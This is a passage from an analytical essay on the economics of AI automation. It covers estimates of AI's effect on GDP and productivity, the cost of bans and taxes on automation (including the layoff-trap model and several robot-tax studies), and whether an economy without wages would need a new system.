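AI already raises US output, largely independently of its effect on productivity, because companies are spending roughly $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment in them. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much this raises GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. But about three quarters of it went on imports, which do not count towards GDP, so the buildout alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Including the effect of the stock market boom, the figure was 0.6 per cent.

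These gains come from building and buying things and would fade if the boom ended. Furman's simulation leaves out any increase in what workers can produce with AI, and he calls the signs of such an increase "debatable and not large". Large gains could still come later. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that heavy investment usually comes before measurable productivity gains when a technology has uses throughout the economy.

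Output per hour in the United States grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from 3.6 per cent, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and growth over the full year was 2.4 per cent. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturing productivity grew by 0.3 per cent in the first estimate. The growth therefore came mainly from outside factories, where one would look for an effect of language models.

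Economists disagree about whether AI caused the recent improvement in productivity. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that firms were starting to benefit from earlier investment. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had only small effects on total productivity, and attributed the recent improvement mostly to causes that predate generative AI. The economists interviewed in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) pointed to strong spending and slow growth in hours worked. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use the resources they already have.

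In an interview for Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?", July 2026), Furman guessed that AI had contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019. He thought that most firms had not yet used AI on a large scale, and that some had become less productive while they worked out how to use it. Perhaps 10 per cent of firms had made large gains. He expected productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent, well short of the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov accepted that AI had raised productivity in some fields, but denied that an "AI miracle" explained the growth in US labour productivity in 2024 and 2025.

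If Furman's guess is right, AI has already delivered about three quarters of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years. But the data are also consistent with AI having added almost nothing so far.

### So-so automation and the cost per job

The same arithmetic gives the cost of a ban, which is the saving that the machine would have made. So-so automation replaces workers while saving little, so banning it is cheap. Suppose two bans each protect 100 jobs, and each worker costs $50,000 a year:

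| | Machine saves 5% | Machine saves 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the workers | $5 million | $5 million |
| Yearly cost of the machines | $4.75 million | $2 million |
| Output lost each year under the ban | $250,000 | $3 million |
| Output lost per job kept | $2,500 | $30,000 |

Keeping each job costs twelve times as much under the second ban as under the first. If the country enacts both bans, it keeps 200 jobs and gives up $3.25 million a year. If it bans only the so-so machine, it keeps half the jobs and gives up 8 per cent of the possible gain. Premise 3 would be false for such a selective law.

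The table is calculated as if everyone replaced by a machine finds other work of equal value. If 5 of the 100 workers replaced by the so-so machine never worked again, their lost output would cancel out the saving.

Firms can still profit from buying so-so machines, even if the machines are not particularly productive. In a 2019 Project Syndicate article, Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that governments encourage such purchases by taxing labour while giving companies tax breaks on equipment.

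A selective ban would be hard to write, because the government would need to know how much each machine saves, and firms that wanted to automate would have a reason to exaggerate the savings. The savings would also change as prices fell. If the price of the so-so machine halved, it would save 52.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent, and the cost of the ban would rise from $2,500 to $26,250 per job. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling rapidly, so legislators would have to review the ban often.

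### When full replacement is not the cheapest choice

The two bans treat automation as all or nothing, but a firm can also let AI do part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied how much of a task firms would automate if they simply minimised costs. For 420 tasks that involve interpreting images, they surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about the accuracy each task requires. They combined the answers with experiments on how much data and computing a model needs to become more accurate.

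An AI system with good accuracy can be fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more. A firm therefore often does best to automate only part of the work and have people handle what the AI cannot do reliably. Suppose the 100 workers who cost $5 million inspect products, and an AI system costing $500,000 a year can take over 60 per cent of their work. The firm keeps 40 inspectors for $2 million and spends $2.5 million in total. If a system accurate enough to replace everyone costs $3.5 million, full automation is cheaper than using no AI but more expensive than partial automation.

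In this example, a law against replacing all the inspectors would cost the firm nothing, because the firm would keep 40 of them anyway, but it wouldn't protect the other 60. If a law made the firm keep all 100 and have them work without the AI, the firm would forgo $2.5 million a year. If the law let the inspectors use the AI, they could inspect more products, and the firm might recover part of that money if it could sell the extra products.

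Li and colleagues found that individual firms could profitably automate only about 11 per cent of the work exposed to computer vision, measured by pay, and that most of the saving came from partial automation. But that share rises sharply when many firms use the same system. If ten firms split the cost of the inspection system, replacing everyone costs each of them $350,000, compared with $2.05 million for the mixture. Firms buy most language models as shared services, so the case for partial automation is weaker for office work than for specialised vision systems. The case is strongest where each firm would need its own data and its own model.

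### A one-off loss or slower growth

A restriction can lower output by a fixed percentage or slow its growth, and slower growth is much more expensive in the long run. The table compares a permanent 2 per cent loss with a fall in annual growth from 2.5 to 2 per cent:

| Years after the rule begins | Output lost with a one-off 2% fall | Output lost with slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
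| 5 | 2% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 2% | 9.3% |
| 50 | 2% | 21.7% |

In the slow-growth case, output grows by 2 per cent a year instead of 2.5, and after 20 years it is about 91 per cent of what it would have been (1.02²⁰ ÷ 1.025²⁰). Voters might overlook this loss because growth is only half a point lower in any one year.

Banning one machine mostly causes a one-off loss. The loss grows as the machine gets cheaper, but for a small group of jobs it cannot be much more than the cost of employing the people who do them. A rule covering a large part of the economy is more dangerous, because the protected work can limit output everywhere else. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) models this using the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Acemoglu sets this elasticity at about 0.5, which means tasks are poor substitutes.

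Suppose a law protects a fifth of all tasks. Output from the other tasks rises tenfold, while output from the protected ones stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.8/10 + 0.2/1) ≈ 3.6

Without the law, output would have risen tenfold. The law covers a fifth of the economy but prevents about 70 per cent of that gain, which supports premise 3.

The law forgoes less output if displaced workers can move into the protected tasks. Suppose workers were spread evenly across all tasks, and everyone displaced from the automated ones moves into the protected ones. Output in the protected tasks rises fivefold, total output rises by a factor of 8.3, and the law forgoes less than a fifth of the gain. Nobody could retrain an entire workforce so completely, but the comparison matters for how governments write such laws. A rule that reserves nursing for people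 forgoes much less output if hospitals can hire many more nurses than if the number of nurses stays fixed.

### Whether restrictions would slow research

AI could also raise growth by speeding up research, which Acemoglu's estimate does not include. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already appear to be speeding it up, and they cite the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, AlphaFold in protein research, and coding tools that accelerate work on AI itself. If a restriction on employers also slowed this research, the lost output would grow every year.

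A law that reserved call-centre or lorry-driving jobs for people would not stop laboratories from using AI, but it could slow research indirectly by reducing the revenue that AI companies spend on developing better models. Protecting one small occupation would barely affect that revenue, while forbidding firms to replace office workers would remove a large part of the market. A restriction in one country would matter less if AI companies could sell elsewhere, and that country could still use many of the resulting discoveries.

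Rules that protect jobs within research would have a more direct effect. If AI can design a thousand drugs but the law requires people to carry out every laboratory test, drug development can go no faster than the tests. Economists expect such bottlenecks to matter even without a law. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models in which tasks that are hard to improve keep growth from accelerating even after AI automates much of research. In one model, though, growth can still accelerate if automation advances fast enough. A legislator who wanted to protect jobs without slowing growth would therefore do well to exempt laboratories and clinical trials from such rules.

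### The cost under low and high estimates

The output lost to a restriction depends on how much AI would add and what share of that gain the restriction prevents. The table shows the loss after ten years for a narrow rule that prevents a tenth of the gain and a strict one that prevents four fifths. All figures are percentages of what output would be without AI. The estimates do not all measure exactly the same thing, but they differ by far more than that could explain.

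| Estimate | AI's gain after ten years | Cost of the narrow rule | Cost of the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Filippucci and Schief, upper figure | 6% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Goldman Sachs | 16% | 1.6% | 13% |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | 100% | 10% | 80% |

In an economy with the United States' current GDP of roughly $34 trillion, the strict rule would cost about $180 billion a year by Acemoglu's estimate and over $4 trillion a year by Goldman Sachs's.

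Someone who accepts premise 1 cannot simply use the first row to argue that strict regulation would forgo little output. Acemoglu's gain is small partly because AI takes over less than 5 per cent of tasks, so few jobs would need protection. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, output doubles because machines are on their way to doing every task. In general, the more work AI can do, the more output a country gives up by keeping people in that work.

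Widespread so-so automation would be the exception. If AI took over tasks worth half of GDP but saved only 5 per cent on each, the whole gain would be about 2.5 per cent of GDP, and a government could protect an enormous number of jobs by forgoing that gain. It probably couldn't do so for long, because the forgone gain would grow as AI became cheaper.

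## When slowing automation raises incomes

Economists usually estimate the cost of a restriction by assuming that if a machine saves a firm money, it also makes the country richer. If that assumption is wrong, slowing automation may cost less than premise 3 implies, or even leave people better off. Several economists have built models in which firms automate too much or too quickly. Most of these economists accept that slower automation would lower output, but they also consider who receives the income and when.

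### The layoff trap

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas go furthest, arguing in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026) that competition can make firms automate so much that owners lose as well as workers. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings on wages, but when those workers spend less, its competitors lose most of the sales. Falk and Tsoukalas call this a demand externality (an externality is a cost that falls on someone other than whoever causes it).

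One of their examples has seven identical firms. A task costs 1 if a person does it and 0.30 if AI does it, so automating the task saves the firm 0.70. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, so their income falls by 0.70. Workers spend half their income on what the seven firms sell, so the firms' combined sales fall by 0.35. The firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only 0.05 in sales.

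The first task that a firm automates therefore adds 0.65 to its own profit but only 0.35 to the profits of all seven firms together. Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, and the firm stops when the extra cost of integrating AI cancels out its gain:

share each firm automates = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k* = (0.70 − 0.05) ÷ 1 = 65%

share that maximises joint profit = (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k* = (0.70 − 0.35) ÷ 1 = 35%

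Here *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* is the loss of sales, *N* is the number of firms, and *k* is the friction, or how steeply the cost of integrating AI rises. Once a firm has automated half its tasks, automating the next task gains the firm 0.15 and costs the other six firms a combined 0.30.

The table shows the results for each firm, counting its whole wage bill before automation as 1:

| Share of tasks automated | Change in the firm's profit | Income of its present and former workers |
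|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 35% | +0.061 | 0.755 |
| 65% | +0.016 | 0.545 |

By automating 65 per cent of tasks instead of 35, the firms lose nearly three quarters of the profit they could have made. A single firm cannot avoid a loss by holding back. If it stopped at 35 per cent while the other six went on to 65, its profit would be 0.029 lower than before anyone automated. The 35 per cent rate is best only for owners, and workers would prefer even less automation. Falk and Tsoukalas chose this benchmark to show that there is a case for restraint even if a government cares only about profits.

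The trap is worst when machines save little. Suppose AI costs 0.80 per task instead of 0.30, and integrating it costs nothing. Each firm saves 0.20 on every task it automates and bears only 0.05 of the lost sales, so it automates everything. But each automated task reduces the firms' combined sales by 0.35, more than the 0.20 it saves, so they would all be better off if none of them automated.

### Six policies against the trap

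Falk and Tsoukalas recommend an automation tax equal to the harm that a firm does to others, which economists call a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou. In the example, each automated task costs the other six firms 0.30, so the tax is 0.30 per task. It doubles the cost of using AI, and firms then stop at 35 per cent. The table applies their formulas for this tax and five other policies to the same seven firms:

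| Policy | Share firms automate | Share that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises income recovery from 30% to 65% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Agreement among six of the seven firms | 40% (the seventh firm 65%) | 35% |
| Automation tax of 0.30 per task | 35% | 35% |

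A basic income doesn't change the gap because people receive it whether or not they have a job. Someone who is laid off still loses 0.70, and the firms still lose 0.35 in sales. A tax on profits also fails. If the government takes a fifth of all profit, a firm's gains and losses from automating both shrink by a fifth, so the most profitable amount of automation stays the same.

Sharing profits with workers helps a little, because they spend some of the money on the firms' products. No firm would do this voluntarily, since it would get back only about 0.07 in sales for each unit of profit it gave away. An agreement between firms to limit automation would help more if they kept to it, but each firm could earn more by automating further, and its rivals could not easily check.

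Retraining makes automation less harmful without slowing it. In the example, firms automate slightly more, but the jointly optimal level of automation rises much more, so the gap between the two shrinks by half. If displaced workers recovered their entire income, the gap would disappear, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore go too far when they claim in their abstract that only a tax can solve the problem. They do point out, however, that displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings in the past.

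They also say that the tax can benefit both owners and workers, depending on who gets the revenue. If the government paid all of it to workers as a fixed sum, each firm's profit would be 0.009 higher than before automation, compared with 0.016 higher without the tax. The government would have to return more than a seventh of the revenue to the firms to make owners better off too.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects to how the paper models it. Falk and Tsoukalas treat it as a constant amount of extra spending, so it cannot affect firms' decisions in the model, whatever its other values. Santens argues that people with a secure income can afford to retrain, wait for a suitable job or start a business. A basic income would then raise the share of lost income that displaced workers recover, which would narrow the gap as retraining does.

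This is a fair criticism of the paper's abstract, which lists basic income among the policies that fail. In the text, Falk and Tsoukalas warn that their result does not cover every form of basic income. But Santens's argument needs evidence that recipients find better work, because the gap would widen if they stayed out of work longer. He also rejects the aim of slowing automation, and would tax it mainly to pay for a dividend.

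### What the model leaves out

In the basic version of the model, AI and people produce the same amount per task, so automation never changes output. When spending falls, prices fall until customers buy everything the firms produce. Suppose seven firms produce one unit each and customers other than the workers spend 10 in total, the figure in one of the paper's illustrations. Each unit then sells for 1.81 if firms automate 35 per cent of tasks, and for 1.70 if they automate 65 per cent.

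Customers buy seven units either way. With more automation, the workers' share of the goods falls from 21 to 16 per cent, and other customers get the rest. The workers' loss is real and matters, but most of the lost revenue is a gain to customers who pay less. Falk and Tsoukalas count wages and profits in money, so their measure of welfare leaves out what customers gain from lower prices.

This omission matters more when AI raises output. In one extension of the model, AI can produce more per task than a person. This gives firms another reason to automate, because the firm with the most output wins customers from its rivals. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that better AI widens the gap between how much firms automate and the joint optimum. If AI produces twice as much as a person in the seven-firm example, every firm automates everything and together they produce 14 units. The joint optimum is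 still 35 per cent automation, which would produce only 9.45 units and which few people would consider best for society. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the gains in consumption here, and say they do not claim that more productive AI lowers welfare overall.

The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the sector's products. Another extension lets them spend some there. If they spent half, firms in the example would automate 61 per cent of tasks instead of 65, so the gap would narrow only slightly. The gap also remains in extensions that let wages fall as people lose their jobs or let new firms enter the market. All these extensions keep the same measure of welfare, so they show that firms still automate more than would maximise their joint profit, but they don't show that society loses.

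Governments and central banks could also replace some of the missing demand. A one-off increase in public spending would work like the basic income in the model, raising every firm's sales without changing its decisions. But if the central bank cut interest rates or the government spent more every time layoffs reduced demand, by enough to make up for the lost spending, automating a task would no longer reduce other firms' sales. In the example, firms would then automate 70 per cent of tasks, which would also be the best share for them as a group.

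In practice, central banks respond to spending in the whole economy and cannot direct it to one industry, and they can do little once interest rates are close to zero. Neither was the problem in late 2026, when the US Federal Reserve was raising rates, as central banks do when they want to restrain spending. Displaced workers would still be poorer than before. But replacing lost demand is an ordinary task for economic policy, and a government could attempt it without taxing AI. (Whether an entire economy could run out of buyers is a larger question than this model of one sector can answer.)

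A better argument for restraint is that displaced workers may produce much less in their new jobs. They recover 30 per cent of their income. If all of that comes from new jobs that pay them what they produce, a worker who used to do work worth 1 now does work worth only 0.30. The firm spends 0.30 on AI, plus the cost of integrating it, to replace that worker. It still profits because it saves a wage of 1. But because the worker could not find comparable work, the AI costs at least as much as the worker's new output is worth, and society gains nothing even if customers have plenty to spend.

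Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a weakness in the economy but have not shown that it is already doing damage. Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be a sign of damage, especially in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support. AI has not yet noticeably reduced total employment in the United States, so any effect on demand must be small.

### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

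*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues for slowing automation on grounds that do not depend on firms losing customers. When a machine takes over an occupation, the people in it earn less for several years while they retrain or look for other work. Their income later partly recovers, and they would like to borrow against those future earnings, but banks are reluctant to lend to someone who has just lost a job.

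Suppose an investment in automation costs a worker $1,000 this year but earns the same worker $1,500 in five years. A worker who could borrow at normal rates would welcome the investment, but one with no savings might miss rent payments this year and would rather it didn't happen. Firms compare present costs with later profits at the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who can save and borrow. They therefore automate faster than displaced workers would choose, even after counting what those workers gain later.

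Beraja and Zorzi's tax on automation starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its eventual level. If automation proceeds at a steady rate, it gets about 40 per cent of the way in 16 years instead of 50 per cent, and reaches the same end point later.

Beraja and Zorzi measure the gain as the percentage rise in consumption that would make people equally well off. The overall gain is 0.20 per cent. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 per cent, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations lose 0.08 per cent. In the simpler, theoretical version of the model, a tax combined with help for people changing jobs can benefit displaced workers without harming anyone, but in the version they fitted to US data, some people lose. Their working paper (Beraja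 and Zorzi 2022) put the overall gain at 4 per cent, twenty times the later estimate.

A government that could give displaced workers enough money at the right time would not need the tax. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the average worker in an automated occupation would need about $20,000 in wage supplements to gain as much as they would from the tax. These supplements would cost far more than the United States spends on its existing programme for workers displaced by trade, whereas the tax raises revenue. But if AI raises productivity by anything close to the larger forecasts, a country could afford the supplements, and paying displaced workers while letting automation continue could be the better policy.

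### Taxing robots to raise workers' pay

A standard result in public finance, proved by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees in 1971, is that governments should not tax the things firms use in production. Such taxes waste resources, and a government can redistribute income with less waste by taxing people instead. The result applies to robots only if the government can tax different kinds of workers at different rates, even when they earn the same.

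In *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2017), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles drop that condition. In their model, the government can see what people earn but not what work they are able to do. It wants to help routine workers, such as clerks and machine operators, whom robots can replace. If it is generous to everyone on a low income, some better-paid people will cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax reduces this problem by raising demand for routine workers, which narrows the pay gap before the government redistributes anything.

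Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a robot tax of 7 per cent in the first decade, 3 per cent in the second, 1 per cent in the third and nothing after that, when the people who chose routine work before robots became cheap have retired. Young people can still choose other occupations, and a permanent tax would encourage them to train for work that machines will soon do. Ending the tax on schedule would be hard, though, because some routine workers would always be unable to retrain, and the government would be tempted to extend it for their sake. Guerreiro and colleagues also reject Bill Gates's 2017 argument that a robot tax would replace lost taxes on wages. In their model, automation raises output and total tax revenue.

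In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) reach similar rates with fewer assumptions about how production works. They use evidence on how industrial robots changed US wages at different income levels between 1990 and 2007 to calculate how large a tax that effect would justify. Their main estimate in the April 2022 manuscript is 4.3 per cent, and other assumptions give between 3.8 and 6.4 per cent. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), MIT's announcement of the published article, gives a lower range of 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value.

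Their method also implies that, for a given effect on relative wages, the tax should be lower when firms spend more on the technology. Chinese imports changed relative wages in the United States about as much as robots did, but Americans spent far more on them, so the recommended tariff is only 0.07 per cent. Firms already spend much more on AI than they did on industrial robots in 2007, so AI would need to change relative wages much more than robots did to justify a tax of 4 per cent.

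Costinot and Werning find, in a simplified version of their model, that the best tax on robots falls as robots improve, even though inequality rises. This is because each additional robot then has less effect on relative wages, so taxing it does less to narrow the pay gap.

### Slower adoption and slower invention

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) presents the clearest case for gradual change. It estimates what the United States should have done when machines and software took over routine jobs from the 1980s. Only 2.7 per cent of workers moved out of these jobs each year, so about half would still have been there after 25 years. Their incomes fell by 12 per cent between 1985 and 2000 and, in the model, recover by 2025.

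Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a tax on automation of 7.5 to 10 per cent between 1985 and 1995 would have been best. The rate would then have fallen, reaching 1 per cent by 2020 in the fastest version. They estimate that automation without the tax made the affected workers 1 to 3 per cent worse off over their lifetimes, and that with the tax those workers would have lost nothing and might have gained up to 1 per cent. In their model, the tax is still worthwhile when the government can also make income taxes and benefits more generous, because it specifically helps people in disrupted jobs rather than everyone with a low income.

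They found no benefit from slower technical progress, even without a tax. Slowing progress and taxing machines can lead firms to make the same decisions but have different costs. The two machines from the comparison of bans cost $4.75 million and $2 million a year, and each can replace workers who cost $5 million. A 10 per cent tax raises the machines' costs to $5.225 million and $2.2 million. Firms reject the first machine, which would have saved only $250,000, and still buy the second. The government collects $200,000, which it can give to displaced workers.

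If slower invention had made both machines 10 per cent more expensive, firms would make the same choices, but nobody would receive the extra $200,000 because it would pay for a worse machine. Similarly, a moratorium on data centres makes AI scarcer without raising revenue.

A tax also avoids the main difficulty of selective bans, because firms work out how much each machine saves. If the tax is modest, they give up only the machines that save little. If the price of a so-so machine later halves, firms will buy it despite the tax, without any change in the law.

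### When to start taxing AI

Most of these estimates concern robots and software that replaced routine work. AI may instead reduce the pay of office workers, who mostly earn more than manual workers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI lowers the wages of cognitive workers relative to those of manual workers. At first this narrows the pay gap, which helps a government that wants to redistribute income to manual workers, so the best policy at that stage is to subsidise AI and tax traditional machinery.

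Growiec and colleagues would reverse this once AI is good enough at cognitive work that people in office jobs consider switching to manual ones. From then on, they think the government should tax AI and subsidise manual work and traditional machinery. Adding a basic income to the model does not change these conclusions. Growiec and colleagues do not estimate a tax rate or a date for the reversal, and their model does not cover how long displaced workers take to find new jobs, which is the main concern of Beraja and Zorzi and of Lehr and Restrepo.

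The research therefore disagrees about timing as well as rates:

| Source | When to tax | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falk and Tsoukalas | While displaced workers' incomes remain lower | 0.30 per task in the example, equal to the cost of the AI |
| Beraja and Zorzi | From the start, for about 25 years | 5%, rising to 7%, then falling |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | From the start, for 30 years | 7%, 3% and 1% in successive decades |
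| Costinot and Werning | No set end, but less as robots improve | 3.8% to 6.4% |
| Lehr and Restrepo | From the start, for 35 years or more | 7.5% to 10% in the first decade, then falling |
| Growiec and colleagues | Once office workers consider manual jobs | No estimate |

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites work by Thuemmel that also recommends subsidies at first and a tax later, as machines get cheaper and inequality grows. Taxing early makes sense if the main problem is that people in threatened jobs need time to move to other work. If the aim is to reduce lasting inequality, the timing depends on whether the workers who lose income to AI were well paid before.

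The tax rates are all 10 per cent or less, except in Falk and Tsoukalas's invented example. Taxes of this size would delay some automation but leave most of it profitable. These models therefore support mild restraint, which is not one of the dilemma's two options. They do not support a rule strict enough to keep most people in their current jobs, and they do not contradict premise 3 as a claim about such a rule.

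### When taxes already favour machines

Less automation would clearly raise total output in one case. Suppose someone would do a job for $40,000 a year, but taxes on employment raise the employer's cost to $50,000. An untaxed machine that does the same job costs $45,000. The firm saves $5,000 by buying the machine, but the country uses $45,000 of resources to replace work that would have cost $40,000, which leaves it $5,000 poorer unless the worker finds something better to do.

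Beraja and Zorzi note that the US tax system favours automation. The obvious remedy is to lower taxes on employment or remove tax breaks for equipment. If that proves impossible, a tax on machines is a substitute. In the example, a charge of just over $5,000 on the machine would make the firm keep the worker. This argument justifies only a tax that offsets the existing bias, because a higher one would distort firms' choices towards keeping workers.

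### What the tax would apply to

An industrial robot is a separate machine with a price, so a government can tax it fairly easily. AI that replaces office workers may be part of a program that a firm bought for other reasons, and the same program can help one employee and replace another. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research arguing that robot and automation taxes may be hard to define, administer and justify.

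Governments have mostly avoided the problem by targeting something they can identify. South Korea's policy, often described as the first robot tax, only reduced a tax credit for investment in automation. Beraja and Zorzi also mention Nevada's tax on autonomous vehicles and a proposal in Geneva to tax automated cashiers. Dizikes reports that European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but did not enact one.

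*Position* (2026) lists five forms a robot tax could take, including a higher corporate tax, an end to tax deductions for automation equipment, and higher taxes on the gains of those who profit from automation. Tax authorities are familiar with the corporate tax, but companies can shift profits abroad, and in Falk and Tsoukalas's model the tax would not change how much firms automate. Ending deductions would affect how much they automate, but officials would have to decide which equipment and software count as automation.

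The fourth form is a charge on layoffs caused by automation. *Position* rates it as hard for authorities to audit, and firms could avoid it by not replacing people who leave, as many already do to reduce junior staff. The fifth is a payroll tax reform to make employing people cheaper. This needs no definition of automation, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue from other sources.

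*Position* argues for taxing the tokens that AI companies charge for. Providers already count them, so the tax would be easier to audit and would rise with use. But a token tax would fall equally on a doctor who uses AI to write notes and a company that uses it to replace its accounts department. It would also tax lengthy reasoning more heavily, whether or not the model replaces anyone, and would not cover machines that do not run on language models. Firms that run open models on their own computers would have to report their own use.

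Falk and Tsoukalas think tax authorities could estimate how much each firm automates from payroll and purchasing records. The estimate would not have to be exact. In their example, a tax of 0.15 per task, half the ideal rate, would still remove three quarters of the loss in joint profit. A tax of 0.60, twice the ideal rate, would reduce automation to 5 per cent and leave firms no better off than they would be without a tax, even if they got the revenue back.

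Like a ban, a tax in only one country could send work abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a border charge like those some governments have designed for carbon emissions. For services, such a charge would depend on foreign suppliers reporting how much of the work AI had done, and they would have an incentive to understate it.

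## What would count as a new economic system

Economists who favour taxing automation mostly propose modest rates, which would leave most automation profitable. A country could adopt such a tax and still reach the point where few people earn much from work. According to premise 4, that country could not keep its present economic order. Whether this is true depends on what counts as part of that order, and people who expect AI to end capitalism seldom specify this.

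### Reform and replacement

An economic system is defined by who owns assets, what directs production and how income is distributed. In most rich countries, private owners hold most of the assets, firms competing for customers direct most production, and most households live mainly on wages. A reform, such as raising pensions or the top rate of income tax, changes how much people receive or pay but leaves these arrangements in place. Moving most assets to a different kind of owner, or stopping markets from directing most production, would create a new system. AI could end wages as the main source of household income without causing either change, and writers disagree about whether that alone would amount to a new system.

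According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marx regarded widespread wage labour, with no alternative to it, as a necessary condition of capitalism. By that definition, capitalism would end if most people stopped working for wages, even if the same families still owned the same companies. This makes premise 4 true by definition, but it doesn't follow that anything else about the economy would have to change.

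Definitions of socialism are usually based on ownership. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a system socialist only if it rejects private ownership of the means of production, and notes that "market socialists" would keep wages, profit-seeking firms and markets. By this criterion, a country where robots did all the work but private shareholders owned them would not be socialist.

Some real cases help to test these definitions:

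| Economy | Who owns most productive assets | What directs most production | Where most households get their income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain around 1950 | Private owners, with coal, railways and electricity in state hands | Markets | Wages, plus larger state benefits |
| Norway | Private owners, alongside a large state oil fund | Markets | Wages |
| Kuwait and Qatar | The state owns the oil, private owners much of the rest | The state for oil, markets for much else | State salaries and benefits for citizens, private wages for most foreigners |
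| Soviet Union | The state | A central plan | Wages |

The Soviet Union replaced its economic system about as completely as any country has, yet nearly everyone there worked for a wage. Wages alone therefore do not distinguish one system from another. Post-war Britain nationalised roughly a fifth of its economy and made health care free, but private firms kept the rest and continued to compete for customers, so this was a very large reform rather than a new system.

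Norway's oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in early 2025, or more than $300,000 per resident, according to The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. The fund mostly holds small stakes in foreign companies that it does not run. A 3 per cent return would give each Norwegian about $9,000 a year, so Norwegians still need jobs.

The Gulf states come closest to being countries whose citizens live on an asset. Eibl points out in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East* that the Gulf regimes with plentiful resources and few workers have all built generous welfare systems. Most employed citizens of Kuwait and Qatar work for the government, which pays them from oil and gas revenue, while shops, banks and many other businesses are private. If these count as market economies, so would an automated country that shared out its income from AI in a similar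 way. The comparison is imperfect because foreigners do most of the private-sector work and foreign customers buy the oil.

Premise 4 therefore has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that most people would need a source of income other than wages, which is plainly true if wages disappear. The strong version is that private ownership or markets would also have to end. Supporting the strong version requires a reason why a market economy cannot work without wages.

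### Households and customers

Wages support households, pay for much of what firms sell, fund the state and give workers bargaining power. Only the first of these roles is easy to assess. About half of all Americans have no job, because they are children, pensioners, students or carers, or cannot find work. They live on savings, benefits and relatives' wages. Without wages, they and their working relatives would need income from assets or the government. Markets can function while many people are destitute, as they did in the nineteenth century, so hunger would be a reason to change the system but would not by itself stop it from working.

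Martin Ford's argument that machines do not buy what they make is a more direct threat to markets. Suppose automation doubles an economy's output from 100 to 200 while wages fall from 60 to 20. Workers spend everything they earn, owners spend 30 per cent of their profits, and there is no foreign trade:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
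| Workers' spending | 60 | 20 |
| Owners' spending | 12 | 54 |
| Total consumption | 72 | 74 |
| Output left for other buyers | 28 | 126 |

Output has grown by 100 and consumption by only 2, so firms can sell everything they produce only if investment and public spending rise from 28 to 126. Each 100 of sales now produces only 37 of consumption (10 from wages and 27 from profits). If investment and public spending stayed at 28, total sales would therefore fall from 100 to about 44 (28 ÷ 0.63), even though firms could produce 200.

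This would be a catastrophic slump, but a government could prevent it without abolishing private ownership. If it taxed 100 of the 180 in profits and gave the money to people who spent all of it, consumption would be 144, or 72 per cent of output, the same share as before. Owners would keep 80, twice their original profit. The government could also buy more, or owners could spend more of their income.

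Investment could also fill the gap, but if public spending took none of the 126, investment would have to be 63 per cent of output. Even China, which is known for heavy investment, has invested only somewhat over 40 per cent. Firms also usually invest in order to sell something to consumers later, so if most people's incomes never recovered, the owners would need another purpose for the machines.

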